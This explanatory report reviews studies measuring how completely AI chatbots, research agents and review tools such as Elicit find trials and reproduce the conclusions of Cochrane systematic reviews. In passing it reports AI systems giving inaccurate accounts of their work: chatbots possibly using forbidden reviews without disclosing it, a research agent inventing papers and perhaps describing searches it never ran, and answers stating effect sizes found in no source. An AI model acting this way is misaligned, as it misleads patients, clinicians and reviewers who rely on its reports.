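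Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a trial with 100 participants has a 50% chance of appearing in at least one answer, which is odds of 1 to 1. An otherwise similar trial with 200 participants would have odds of 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance. After two more doublings, to 800 participants, the chance would be about 77%.

The regression is weaker evidence about the other features. Earlier research had found that language models favour highly cited papers, and the estimate here agrees, with odds about 23% higher for each doubling of the citation rate. But with only 20 reviews, the interval was wide enough to include no effect. The interval for open access was wider still, from roughly half to one and a half times the odds. The test was too small to detect a 23% difference in odds, so it doesn't show that citations and open access are irrelevant.

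Another problem is that the regression used only the 330 studies with complete data, because Liu and colleagues often couldn't find citation or open-access data for the others. The excluded studies are probably obscure, and chatbots are most likely to miss obscure studies. The model also left most of the variation unexplained, so whether a study appeared must have depended heavily on things that Liu and colleagues did not measure, perhaps including its country of origin or the wording of its abstract.

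Several things could explain why the chatbots cited large trials more often. Search engines may rank famous trials higher, and large trials may appear more often in training data and on websites. Chatbots may also select large trials because their results are more reliable, which would be sensible for a short answer. Or size may only be correlated with the real cause, such as publication in a prominent journal. Liu and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they could not see how the chatbots searched for and ranked studies. Whatever the cause, the omissions were not random, and anyone who relies on the chatbots will see less of what small trials found.

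### Citations that were not in the review

The chatbots' answers cited an average of 10.7 studies. On average, 61.9% of the studies in an answer were on the review's list of included studies and 11.4% were on its list of excluded studies. The remaining 26.7%, or almost 3 studies per answer, were on neither list, and Liu and colleagues did not assess whether these were relevant.

The excluded studies are easier to judge because the reviewers gave reasons for excluding them. Together, the 20 reviews listed 932 excluded studies, and the chatbots cited 143 of them at least once. Often the study was outside the review's scope. The reviewers excluded 37 for having the wrong design and 34 for testing a treatment that didn't qualify, sometimes only because of its dose or timing. Eight were more worrying because they fell into a category that covers protocols, unpublished trials, duplicate reports,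 and withdrawn or retracted trials. Presenting a retracted trial as evidence is a serious mistake, but the published categories don't show how many of the eight were retracted.

Invented references were rare. Liu and colleagues found 23 citations that matched no real publication. All came from Claude and made up about 1 in 130 of its citations. Another 3.0% of citations across all three chatbots referred to a real study but had a wrong detail, such as the lead author or the page range. The test did not measure whether the chatbots described the studies correctly or drew sound conclusions from them, so an answer with high recall could still misreport the trials it cites.

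### Mentions of Cochrane reviews

The prompts told the chatbots not to use systematic reviews, partly to stop them from copying the list that Liu and colleagues would score them against. Claude still mentioned a Cochrane review in 66 of its 240 answers. In 17 of these, it stated that it had used a review to find or check primary studies. Eleven answers referred to the review that served as the standard, but only one of them also acknowledged using a review in this way.

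GPT-5.5 and Gemini never mentioned a Cochrane review. This is only weak evidence that they didn't use one, because Liu and colleagues kept only the final answers and had no full record of the chatbots' searches or reasoning. GPT-5.5 could have opened a review, copied its references and cited only the trials. Its 63.1% therefore measures the share of included studies that appeared in its answers, and may overstate how many it would find if no review existed. Claude's mentions of Cochrane reviews may also make it look worse than it deserves, since the other two may have used reviews without disclosing them.

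### Earlier chatbots

Older chatbots found far fewer studies. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli, Descamps and colleagues, 2024) tested the July 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, using 11 systematic reviews of treatments for the rotator cuff, the group of tendons around the shoulder joint. The reviews included 109 papers. GPT-3.5 found 13 of them (12%), GPT-4 found 15 or 16 (about 14%; the article gives both numbers), and Bard found none.

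In some ways this test was easier than the one in 2026. Chelli and colleagues gave the chatbots the reviews' inclusion criteria rather than a broad question. They tried two prompts for each review, one of which specified a minimum number of papers, and kept whichever produced more references. They chose reviews from 2020 so that the GPT models' training data, which ran to September 2021, would cover the literature. Liu and colleagues instead chose reviews that appeared after training had ended.

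The older chatbots fabricated many of their references. GPT-4 returned 119, more than the 109 papers in the reviews, but 29% of them were fabricated, compared with 40% for GPT-3.5 and 91% for Bard. Chelli and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. Only about half of GPT-4's real papers were randomized studies, although the prompt had asked for no other kind.

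Gemini 3.1 Pro's average recall of 17% in 2026 is not much higher than GPT-4's 14%, although Liu and colleagues averaged over answers and Chelli and colleagues pooled all the papers. But a reader who looked up GPT-4's references would soon have noticed that many didn't exist. Gemini's were nearly all real, and most belonged to the review, so the same check would have reassured the reader even though Gemini's answers left out, on average, more than four-fifths of the evidence.

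Gwon, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of Generative AI for Scientific Literature Searches for Systematic Reviews*, reported even lower recall, but their scoring was much stricter. They used one review of 24 randomized trials on Peyronie disease, in which scar tissue makes the penis curve. In April and May 2023 they asked GPT-3.5 639 questions, most of them about one treatment in one database. It listed 1,287 studies, and only one matched a trial in the review.

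Only one reference was a full match, which required every detail to be correct, including page numbers and database identifiers. Four more had the correct title, author, journal and year, and Liu and colleagues would have accepted these. Under their rule, GPT-3.5 found between 1 and 5 of the 24 trials, depending on whether some of the references were to the same trial. That is at most 21% after hundreds of questions, whereas each recall figure in the 2026 test came from a single answer.

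Gwon and colleagues also tested Microsoft's Bing AI, which combined GPT-4 with web search. It invented almost no studies, but it listed only 48 in response to 223 questions, and 2 of those were in the review. More than half of the 48 were not randomized trials, and Bing AI often presented review articles as randomized trials.

Liu and colleagues cite a study of a later generation of chatbots, in which Somer and colleagues (2026) tested six systems on an obstetric meta-analysis of 14 studies. The best, Claude 3.7, found 5 of the 14 (36%). Claude Sonnet 5 averaged almost the same in the 2026 test (37%), but one meta-analysis is far too little evidence to conclude that Claude stopped improving.

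Recall has clearly risen since 2023, but the models, prompts, topics and scoring all changed between these tests, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the rise is due to better models. Better access to the literature probably explains much of it. Gwon and colleagues mention in their discussion that they also tried ChatGPT with a plug-in that searched PubMed, and that it returned 21 of the 24 trials and invented none. They give few details of this test, and the plug-in could return up to 100 papers, so a user may have had to sort through many irrelevant ones. Still, with access to the right database, a chatbot from the same period as those that found one or two trials produced a nearly complete list.

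## What tools built for reviews find, and at which stage they lose studies

Tools built for systematic reviewers show more of their work than chatbots do. They list the papers they retrieved, rejected and kept, so a tester can trace each study included in the completed review and see at which stage, if any, the tool lost it.

### Four places to lose a study

A tool can first lose a study at the index, the stored collection of paper records it searches. If a paper isn't in the index, the tool can't find it, however well the question is worded.

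Tools can also lose studies at retrieval. Many AI tools rank papers by how closely they match the question and keep only a fixed number from the top. If a tool keeps 500 papers, it drops an eligible study ranked 501st.

At the next stage, screening, the tool compares each retrieved paper with the eligibility criteria and may reject one that the reviewers accepted. Finally, the tool may keep a study but not cite it in the report. Elicit, a commercial research assistant that searches, screens, extracts data and drafts a report, can screen up to 40,000 papers but draws on at most 200 for each report, according to Elicit's own 2026 description, *Elicit Systematic Review*. Few reviews include more than 200 studies, so this limit will rarely matter, but a tool can also omit studies from a much shorter report.

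Overall recall is the product of the recall at each stage, measured among the studies that survived the previous stage. Suppose the index holds 95% of the included studies, the search retrieves 80% of those, screening keeps 90% of what the search retrieved, and the report cites 75% of what screening kept. The report then cites 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.75, or 51%, of the included studies. A company could therefore accurately advertise 90% recall for screening even though the tool's finished report has a recall of 51%.

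Screening tests often start from a set of papers that already contains the eligible studies, so studies missed in the search can't lower the score.

### Elicit in early 2025

Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, traced the papers included in four finished reviews through Elicit's search and screening. Two were Cochrane reviews, one on drugs that widen blood vessels for women having fertility treatment and one on breast reconstruction after mastectomy. The others were an umbrella review (a review of earlier reviews) on the harms of vaping in young people and a scoping review (which maps the research on a broad subject) on the cost-effectiveness of programmes to increase physical activity in the UK. Golder co-wrote the vaping and physical activity reviews.

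In February and March 2025, Lau and Golder entered each review's question into the paid version of Elicit. It searched Semantic Scholar, an index of more than 126 million papers, and kept the 500 it ranked most relevant. Elicit then proposed screening criteria, and Lau and Golder edited them to match the review's own. Elicit scored the papers against the edited criteria and included those that passed a threshold it set automatically.

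Elicit kept 70 (36%) of the 195 papers included in the four reviews. Lau and Golder's counts, added up across the reviews, show the stages at which it lost the other 125.

| Review | Included papers | Not in the index | In the index but not retrieved | Retrieved but screened out | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaping harms | 56 | 5 | 26 | 11 | 14 |
| Physical activity | 50 | 5 | 22 | 11 | 12 |
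| Fertility treatment | 48 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 32 |
| Breast reconstruction | 41 | 0 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 195 | 15 | 76 | 34 | 70 |

Most of the losses happened at retrieval. Semantic Scholar's index held 92% of the included papers, but Elicit's top 500 contained only 58% of those. Paywalls don't explain this well, since 51 of the 76 indexed but unretrieved papers were free to read. Lau and Golder also conclude that the search was a more likely cause than lack of access.

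Elicit then screened out 34 of the 104 included papers it had retrieved. It often gave uncertainty as the reason, for example about a paper's publication year or whether a study took place in the UK. It rejected one fertility trial that was in the Cochrane review, partly because the trial didn't explicitly report outcomes such as live births and miscarriage, which Lau and Golder had named in their question. Cochrane tells reviewers to use outcomes as eligibility criteria only rarely.

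The screening was also inconsistent. Elicit retrieved one paper twice, scored the copies 4.1 and 4.8, and included only the higher-scoring one. In the breast reconstruction review, it rejected a paper with a score of 4.8 but accepted others with the same score. It also accepted nine pre-2015 papers on physical activity, although the criteria excluded them.

Lau and Golder report a slightly higher average sensitivity of 39.5%, ranging from 25.5% for physical activity to 69.2% for fertility treatment. Their average is higher because Elicit found 11 eligible papers that the original reviewers had missed, and Lau and Golder added these to both Elicit's total and the reference set. Against the same enlarged set, the original reviews had an average sensitivity of 94.5%. That figure is a best case because there may be eligible papers that neither the reviewers nor Elicit found.

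The original reviewers helped confirm that the 11 papers were eligible. Four were fertility trials absent from both MEDLINE and Embase, another large medical database. Another paper, on physical activity, was in a database the reviewers searched, but their filter for economic studies removed it. Human searches can thus also lose studies at the index and retrieval stages, though here they lost far fewer than the tools did.

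Lau and Golder found Elicit's average precision "impressively high" at 41.8%, compared with 7.55% for the original searches, but Elicit's figure covers only the papers left after screening, while the 7.55% covers everything the original searches returned. Before screening, Elicit's four lists of 500 papers contained 115 known to be eligible, a precision of about 6%. The screened list could still help someone who wants a few relevant papers quickly, and Lau and Golder recommend Elicit for preliminary searches and as a supplement to ordinary ones.

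### Pfizer and Elicit's evaluation

Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues report much higher figures in *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*. Their abstract for a November 2026 health economics conference gives separate results for searching, screening and data extraction, all measured against Cochrane reviews. Four of the eight authors work for Elicit and four for the drug company Pfizer.

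Elicit's semantic search looks for papers close in meaning to the query instead of requiring particular words. A test of the search used the titles of 888 Cochrane reviews as queries and checked the results against 7,532 included studies that had a working DOI. Average recall was 95.0%, and the search found every such study for most reviews.

Tang and colleagues tested abstract screening by reconstructing the MEDLINE searches of 108 reviews and having the tool classify 6,093 papers. It kept 96.9% of the 931 eligible papers. They tested full-text screening on 377 open-access papers from 74 reviews, and the tool kept 99.5% of the eligible ones.

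Multiplying the three figures gives 0.950 × 0.969 × 0.995, or about 92%. This would be the overall recall if every stage had processed the same studies in sequence, but each stage was tested on a different sample of reviews. The papers in the abstract-screening test came from MEDLINE searches, not from Elicit's own search, and those in the full-text test were all free to read. Tang and colleagues also averaged search recall over reviews but pooled the screening results over papers. The true figure could be higher than 92% if studies that are hard to find are also hard to screen, because the studies the search finds would then be easier to screen than average. It could be lower if papers from outside MEDLINE have poorer abstracts.

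The evaluation also understates how many irrelevant papers a reviewer might have to read, because real searches usually return a much smaller share of eligible papers than the abstract-screening test contained. About 15% of the papers in the test were eligible, and 70.1% of those the tool kept were eligible. The breast reconstruction reviewers, by contrast, screened 6,308 records to find 41. At the sensitivity and specificity that Tang and colleagues measured, the tool would keep about 40 of those 41 and about 470 irrelevant records, so only about 8% of the records it kept would be eligible.

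*Evaluating Elicit's Systematic Literature Review Capabilities*, a May 2026 post on Elicit's blog, gives nearly the same main figures as the abstract. Its author, Pradyumna Prasad, is also an author of the abstract, so both probably describe the same evaluation. Elicit tells customers that it finds 95% of the studies in the final reviews, but doesn't mention that the test excluded studies without a DOI.

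### Why the two evaluations disagree

Lau and Golder's 39.5% reflects losses from both searching and screening, while the 95.0% reflects losses from searching only. Comparing the same stages still leaves large gaps.

| | Lau and Golder | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews used to test the search | 4, of which 2 were Cochrane reviews | 888 Cochrane reviews |
| Query | A full research question | The review's title |
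| Studies counted | All included papers | Included studies with a DOI |
| Results kept from the search | 500 | Not given in the abstract |
| Recall of the search | 53% | 95.0% |
| Sensitivity of abstract screening | 67% | 96.9% |
| Search and screening combined | 36% | About 92%, if multiplied |

Leaving out studies without a DOI probably explains only a little of the gap in search recall. Such studies are often hard to find, but even if Lau and Golder had removed all 15 papers missing from Semantic Scholar, Elicit's recall at retrieval would have risen only from 53% to 58%.

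The choice of reviews matters somewhat more. Elicit retrieved 56 of the 89 papers in Lau and Golder's two Cochrane reviews (63%), compared with 48 of 106 in the vaping and physical activity reviews (45%). Lau and Golder suggest that Elicit is better suited to drug reviews because those reviews have clearer criteria. Counting only the Cochrane reviews, and only papers in the index, would bring Elicit's recall to 67%, still 28 points below the later figure. But two reviews are a very small sample, and Elicit did much better on one than on the other.

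Review size may explain part of the remaining difference. The 888 reviews had an average of 8.5 studies with a DOI, while Lau and Golder's four reviews had between 41 and 56 papers each. Tang and colleagues also averaged recall over reviews, which gives small reviews as much weight as large ones. Their pooled recall would show how much this matters, but the abstract gives only the average.

The number of results kept could make a larger difference. Any search reaches 100% recall if it returns the whole index, so recall at retrieval is hard to interpret without knowing how many results were counted. Lau and Golder counted only the top 500. If Tang and colleagues counted several thousand per review, a study ranked 2,000th would count as found in their test but missed in Lau and Golder's. Breast reconstruction is a large field, and all 21 papers that Elicit missed at retrieval were in Elicit's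 index, so some may have ranked just below the cut-off.

The queries also differed. A Cochrane title such as "Vasodilators for women undergoing fertility treatment" is short and close to the wording of the trials. Lau and Golder's questions were longer and included lists of outcomes or conditions such as "could be funded or provided by local authorities in the UK", which few abstracts would mention. These extra words may have led the search to other papers. A review's title is also a good query for finding the review itself, which could raise recall if the tool used its reference list.

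Elicit may have improved. In April 2023, it found 3 of the 17 studies in an umbrella review, or 18%, in a test by Bernard and colleagues that Lau and Golder describe. Lau and Golder's own results two years later, calculated the same way, ranged from 24% to 67%. Elicit's index has since grown to 138 million papers, and the company has replaced its search. In *Evaluating Elicit's Paper Search*, Elicit compared the old and new versions on 399 user searches, with GPT-5.5 judging which of two papers was more relevant. The comparison used only each version's top ten results, so it can't show whether the new search finds more of the 40 or 50 studies in a large review.

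A newer version is less likely to explain the difference in screening. *How we evaluated Elicit Systematic Review* (2025) reported that the tool correctly kept 94% of papers, while Lau and Golder found that it kept 67% that year. The company's own figure rose by only 3 points, to 97%, in 2026, so the 27-point gap in 2025 is probably due more to how the two teams tested the tool than to its version. The company expected users to start with PDFs they had collected elsewhere and add papers from Elicit's search, whereas Lau and Golder relied on that search alone. If the company tested screening on full PDFs, the tool would have had much more information than an abstract provides.

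Tang and colleagues worked for the vendor, so people with an interest in a high score had a say in the queries, the length of the results list and which studies counted. This does not make their results wrong. Outsiders could check the search result if the company published the number of papers kept for each review and a list of the studies missed. Someone could also run Lau and Golder's four questions, and the four titles, through the current version and compare recall at 500 results with recall at 5,000. That would take little work and would distinguish between most of these explanations.

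### Other tests of searching

Wider surveys of AI search tools give lower figures than Tang and colleagues. A living rapid review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, presented by Adam and updated as evidence appears, found 18 studies of 22 search tools up to October 2025. Median recall was 17% and median precision was 7%, but recall ranged from 0% to 97%, so the median is a poor guide to any particular tool.

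Adam also reports on tools that label records by study design, for example to pick out randomized trials. In seven studies, their median recall was 98% (range 96% to 100%). These tools answer one narrow question about a record they are given, whereas a search tool must find the record among millions, so averaging the two kinds of result into one figure for "AI recall" would be meaningless.

*Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) found only three studies of searching, with recall between 4% and 32%. In one, AI systems took 5 to 57 minutes to design searches that took people 644 minutes. Clark and colleagues last searched in January 2025, so their figures describe systems that are now old. They also accepted only peer-reviewed work and excluded conference abstracts, which would have ruled out Tang and colleagues' evaluation.

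Clark and colleagues' review covered other tasks as well as searching, and most of its 19 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias. Testers often used a single review or whichever reviews were convenient. Some already knew the correct answers or adjusted their prompts to get the best performance. These practices usually make a tool look better than it is, so they are unlikely to explain the low recall.

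AI systems can achieve much higher recall when they write the search terms and leave the searching to a database. The best version in *Chained Prompting* averaged 87% recall and found every target study for 62 of the 81 reviews. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small and already dated model, to extract the elements of the question, list synonyms for each and combine them into a PubMed query. The paper gives an average recall of 10% for the larger GPT-4o with a direct prompt. Dividing the work into steps may therefore matter more than the size of the model.

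A PubMed query returns every matching record, with no cut-off at 500, and someone still has to screen them. *Chained Prompting* did not measure precision, so achieving the 87% may require a lot of reading. The sample was also favourable, since it left out reviews whose searches returned more than 1,000 records. And the model worked out each review's objective from its published title and abstract, which a team starting a new review would not have.

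### Other tests of screening

In *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) tested whether a team could safely stop partway down an AI-ranked list of abstracts instead of reading them all. They repeated the database searches from 25 recent Cochrane reviews, each with at least five included studies, and retrieved 144,120 abstracts. GPT-5 ranked the abstracts for each review from most to least likely to qualify. The prompt gave the population, intervention, comparison and outcomes, plus the abstract of the largest included trial as an example.

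The included studies were reported in 535 papers with main results and 588 supplementary papers, such as protocols and subgroup analyses. GPT-5 ranked 79.4% of the main papers and 65.1% of the supplementary ones in the top 15% of abstracts. A team that read only that top 15% would have read 85% fewer abstracts but missed about a fifth of the main papers.

Finding the remaining fifth of the included studies would have taken nearly all the saved effort. Sung and colleagues found that 89% of the abstracts ranked above the lowest-placed main paper and 96% above the lowest-placed supplementary one. They could not explain why GPT-5 ranked some included studies so low. Recall in this test depends almost entirely on where the team stops screening, so the 79% figure can't be interpreted without the 15% cut-off.

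Sung and colleagues also tried ASReview, a screening tool that learns from each decision a person makes. They gave it three included abstracts for each of ten reviews, then labelled up to 500 more in the order it suggested. This found 89% of the included papers. Because they stopped at 500, they could not tell how many more abstracts they would have had to read to find the rest.

In their review, Clark and colleagues found an even wider range for screening, with AI systems wrongly rejecting between 1% and 83% of eligible studies (median 28%). That median is close to the loss in Lau and Golder's test and about nine times the 3.1% that Tang and colleagues report for abstracts. The systems, prompts and reviews all differed, but the range is a good reason for review teams to check a screening tool on their own topic before trusting it.

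### A research agent on one topic

Bencze, Sokolowski and colleagues tested ChatGPT's built-in research agent in *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* (2025). On 6 May 2025, they gave it detailed eligibility criteria and search terms and told it to search PubMed for papers from 2020 to 2025 on artificial intelligence in dental implant treatment. Two of the researchers did the same search by hand.

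The researchers retrieved 124 papers and included 23. ChatGPT reported retrieving 114 and including 13, but two of the 13 didn't exist. The other 11 were all among the researchers' 23, giving a recall of 47.8%. ChatGPT finished in 19 minutes, while the two researchers spent 13 and 15 hours.

It is unclear at which stage ChatGPT lost the other 12 papers. If it retrieved 114 papers from nearly the same search, it probably had some of the 12 and rejected them. But that number comes from ChatGPT's own account, which also contained two invented papers, and an agent can describe a search it did not carry out. To assign the losses to a stage, a tester would need a log of ChatGPT's queries and the pages it opened.

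This comparison also covered only one topic, and its standard was a search by the same team that ran the comparison, not an independent review. The agent's recall of 47.8% is slightly higher than the average for the chatbots that Liu and colleagues tested in 2026, but the agent had the advantage of precise criteria and ready-made search terms.

### Cochrane's trial of AI tools

*Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which 89% of respondents had used an automation tool, most often for screening. The main obstacle was that reviewers did not know enough about how well the tools worked.

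Cochrane is now testing AI tools in real review updates through a project called CESAR. It selected two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions. The shortlist of nine also included Elicit and otto-SR, which automates much of the review process. Gartlehner discloses in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* that RTI International, one of his two listed affiliations, invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024.

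*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* (2026) is the protocol for a trial of AI tools in abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction across 10 to 15 review updates. For each task, the researchers will compare people working without AI, people working with it, and the AI tool working alone. They can drop or add tools after an interim analysis without restarting the trial, which should help keep the results from going out of date before anyone can use them.

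CESAR also sets a minimum standard in advance. According to Gartlehner, the researchers will stop testing a tool for screening if its sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. Elicit's 67% in Lau and Golder's test would not have met this standard, while the 96.9% that Tang and colleagues report would. The researchers will also run each fully automated task ten times in one day to see how much recall varies.

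Gartlehner argues in *What makes Cochrane’s new AI study innovative?* that tools need testing in real work, not only "on tidy benchmark datasets". The answers for new studies in an ongoing review update haven't been published, so a tool can't have learned them. The disadvantage is the small convenience sample, and the researchers plan only exploratory and descriptive statistics. Cochrane expected results in the latter part of 2026, and none appear to be public yet.

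CESAR does not test searching, so a tool could pass every stage of the trial and still miss much of the evidence if a team also used it to search. In Lau and Golder's test, 91 of the 125 lost papers never reached screening. In guidance published in March 2026, Cochrane accepts AI agents such as Elicit and Undermind for early exploration of the literature but tells reviewers not to use them for formal evidence retrieval.

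## Measuring missing outcomes and conclusions

An AI system can cite every trial in a review and still leave out most of what those trials found. Trials of a painkiller, for example, often measure side effects as well as pain. A summary that cites all of them but reports only the pain relief has a recall of 100%, yet a patient who reads it learns nothing about the risks. To catch such omissions, a tester has to compare the summary with the reviewers' findings as well as their list of studies.

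### Scoring an answer outcome by outcome

The summary-of-findings table in a Cochrane review is a good starting point. In an invented example, reviewers combine 12 trials comparing a knee pain drug with a placebo. An AI system cites all 12 trials and writes: "The drug probably reduces knee pain by about 1.2 points on a 10-point scale. It also improves quality of life."

| Outcome | What the reviewers found | Certainty | Mentioned? | Same effect? | Same certainty? |
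|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 1.2 points lower on a 10-point scale | Moderate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Walking ability | Little or no difference | Moderate | No | – | – |
| Quality of life | 5 points higher on a 100-point scale | Very low | Yes | Yes | No |
| Serious bleeding | 15 per 1,000 people instead of 6 | Low | No | – | – |
| Deaths | No trial measured them | – | No | – | – |

The answer mentions 2 of the 5 outcomes (40%) and reports 1 of the 5 (20%) with the right certainty. The reviewers had very little confidence in the figure for quality of life, so "improves" is far too strong. All the errors make the drug look better than it is, and a recall of 100% for the trials would not show this.

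A tester who gives each outcome one point treats walking ability and serious bleeding as equally important. Reporting benefits and harms separately is more informative. Here the answer covers 2 of the 3 possible benefits and neither of the 2 possible harms.

Benchmarks should also count contradictions separately from omissions. If the answer had added that the drug was safe, it would still score zero for bleeding, but it would leave a reader worse off than if it hadn't mentioned safety.

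### Splitting conclusions into atomic facts

Filling in such a table takes time and medical knowledge. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) automate a similar comparison in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* Their benchmark, SciConBench, takes its questions from the objectives of Cochrane reviews and its reference answers from the review authors' conclusions. They add new reviews every month, and the benchmark had 9,214 questions by October 2026.

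A language model rewrites each objective as a question. Two medical students checked 100 of these questions and judged that 92 kept the meaning of the objective and 96 were clear and answerable. One bad question came from a review of stem cell injections for knee arthritis. The reviewers also aimed to keep their evidence up to date, so the model's question covered both the injections and how to keep the evidence current.

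The scoring relies on atomic facts, statements that each contain one piece of information. For example, "The drug probably reduces knee pain but may increase serious bleeding" contains two. A language model extracts these facts by breaking each sentence into separate statements and replacing vague phrases such as "this treatment" with the name of the treatment. A smaller model then restores any missing comparison or condition and removes duplicates. It also removes irrelevant statements from the AI answers, but not from the reviewers' conclusions, which Jung and colleagues assume are all relevant.

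Two doctors checked 469 of these facts and found that 96.4% were faithful to the original sentence. The errors included lost effect sizes and overstated certainty. In one case, an AI answer said that "some studies" had noted less chemotherapy toxicity with melatonin, but the extracted fact described a more general association. Such errors are rare, but they affect details that the test should measure.

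To measure factual recall, an AI judge then checks whether the AI answer supports each fact in the reviewers' conclusions. To measure factual precision, it checks whether the review supports each fact in the AI answer, contradicts it, or does neither.

- factual recall = reference facts that the answer supports / all reference facts
- factual precision = share of the answer's facts that the review supports × (1 − share that it contradicts)
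- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of factual precision and factual recall, so it is low if either is low. Suppose an answer contains 30 facts, of which the review supports 15 and contradicts 3. Its factual precision is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. If the answer also covers 4 of the 10 facts in the reviewers' conclusions, its factual recall is 40% and its F1 is 0.42.

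A contradiction lowers precision only slightly. If the review contradicted one of the 30 facts, precision would fall from 50% to 48%, even if that fact reversed the finding on deaths.

### Checking the AI judge against doctors

Doctors needed about six minutes to check one fact. The 268 reviews in the main test contain 2,820 reference facts, so a doctor would need about 280 hours to measure one system's factual recall. Jung and colleagues therefore used GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge.

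To validate the judge, two doctors labelled 119 facts for recall and 129 for precision, and a third settled their disagreements. The two doctors agreed on 83% of the recall labels and 69% of the precision labels. The judge agreed with them about as often, at 85% and 70% on average. Precision is harder to label because the labeller has to search the whole review and choose between three answers, whereas recall requires only a yes or no about one paragraph.

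In Jung and colleagues' comparison, the judge matched the final labels on about 90% of the facts for recall and 83% for precision. These figures are probably a little too high, because the team tried 60 combinations of model, prompt and settings on the same labelled facts and kept the best for each task.

The judge also seems to be stricter than the doctors. Its published error rates for recall imply that it credited 38 of 113 sampled facts, a factual recall of 34%, while the doctors credited 45, or 40%. One cause is that the judge can miss medical synonyms. In a check of precision, for example, both doctors accepted that evidence on the common cold and similar infections supported a statement about acute rhinosinusitis, but the judge rejected it because the wording differed.

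If the judge was equally strict throughout the test, the systems covered somewhat more than their scores indicate. Strictness could also affect comparisons between systems, because a system that paraphrases medical terms more freely would lose more points. The labelled facts came from only 13 AI answers, too few to show whether this happened.

### How much the systems left out

Jung and colleagues tested eight models and research agents on 268 reviews published after January 2025, the latest training cutoff among these models. They asked for a one-paragraph conclusion that weighed the quality of the evidence and stated any uncertainty. They also put the questions to three products already in use: Google's AI Overview and AI Mode, which answer search queries, and OpenEvidence, a medical assistant for clinicians.

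The table shows the results when the systems could search the open web, where they might find the review itself.

| System | Factual precision | Factual recall | F1 | Answers with at least one contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 58.0% | 54.1% | 0.522 | 50.8% |
| o3-deep-research (OpenAI) | 62.8% | 48.3% | 0.508 | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 32.9% | 44.6% | 0.344 | 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.5% | 40.9% | 0.382 | 60.8% |
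| Sonar Deep Research (Perplexity), 100 reviews | 38.3% | 39.6% | 0.351 | 61.0% |
| o4-mini-deep-research (OpenAI) | 59.3% | 38.6% | 0.427 | 61.9% |
| Google AI Mode | 44.3% | 38.0% | 0.361 | 59.0% |
| Google AI Overview | 50.8% | 36.7% | 0.384 | 56.3% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro (Perplexity) | 54.7% | 36.3% | 0.392 | 56.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | 22.2% | 0.213 | 62.7% |
| DR Tulu (Ai2) | 30.8% | 17.8% | 0.175 | 47.8% |

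OpenEvidence had the highest factual recall but still left out nearly half of what the reviewers concluded. The eight models and agents did worse, missing between 55.4% and 84.7% of the reference facts pooled over all the reviews. The 55.4% is for o3-deep-research with open access. With the review blocked, every system missed at least 61.8%. These pooled omission rates are slightly higher than the averages in the table imply, probably because answers miss a larger share of the facts in long conclusions.

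The scoring method does not itself explain the low scores. When Jung and colleagues submitted the reviewers' own conclusions as if an AI system had written them, the average F1 was 0.95. This score is a ceiling, not a human baseline, because nobody asked other experts to answer the questions from scratch.

Web access helped less than one might expect. GPT-5.1's factual recall was 38.2% without it, only about 6 percentage points lower than with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 14 points from web access, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 2.

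The last column of the table depends heavily on answer length. GPT-5.1 and DR Tulu each contradicted the review in 4.3% of their statements. But GPT-5.1 averaged 54 facts per answer and DR Tulu only 21, so GPT-5.1's answers were much more likely to contain at least one contradiction. Longer answers also tended to have higher recall and lower precision. The reviewers' own conclusions averaged about 10 facts.

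Newer models do better, but not by much. In September 2026, Jung and colleagues tested seven recent models on 185 reviews published since July 2025, with access to each review blocked. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest F1, 0.411, with a factual precision of 44.0% and a factual recall of 45.0%. The other six scored between 0.299 and 0.324 on F1. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest factual recall, 48.1%, but also the lowest factual precision, 26.4%.

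Under the same restriction, the best F1 in the earlier test was 0.337, from o3-deep-research. The two tests used different sets of reviews, so better models may not explain all of the 0.07 difference. The training data for some of the newest models may also have included the oldest of the 185 reviews.

### Errors in synthesis

Jung and colleagues read 30 of the AI answers to find out why they scored badly. Some gave the wrong direction of effect. For example, reviewers had concluded that surgery to remove the blood clot after a brain haemorrhage may improve recovery and reduce deaths. o3-deep-research wrote that large trials, naming two, had found no statistically significant improvement from early open surgery. That may well describe those trials accurately, but it is a misleading answer to a question about clot removal in general.

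Other answers got the certainty of the evidence wrong. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that high-quality evidence shows the DASH diet, an eating plan for people with high blood pressure, is a powerful way to prevent cardiovascular disease. The reviewers had found its effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive, with evidence of low to very low certainty.

Answers could also be too general. Jung and colleagues often saw them concentrate on a few prominent outcomes. For example, when asked about programmes for young children with obesity, Sonar Reasoning Pro described improvements in weight, diet and physical activity but didn't mention the reviewers' finding that such programmes may slightly improve quality of life.

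They also inspected 20 randomly chosen logs of what the systems searched for, read and wrote. In 18, the system made errors when combining the evidence. Some systems claimed that a treatment works when the evidence was "very uncertain", even after they had retrieved the Cochrane review that contradicted the claim. Others gave precise effect sizes that appeared in none of the pages they had found. Only 6 logs showed problems in finding or choosing sources, such as relying on studies that were old or outside the scope of the question.

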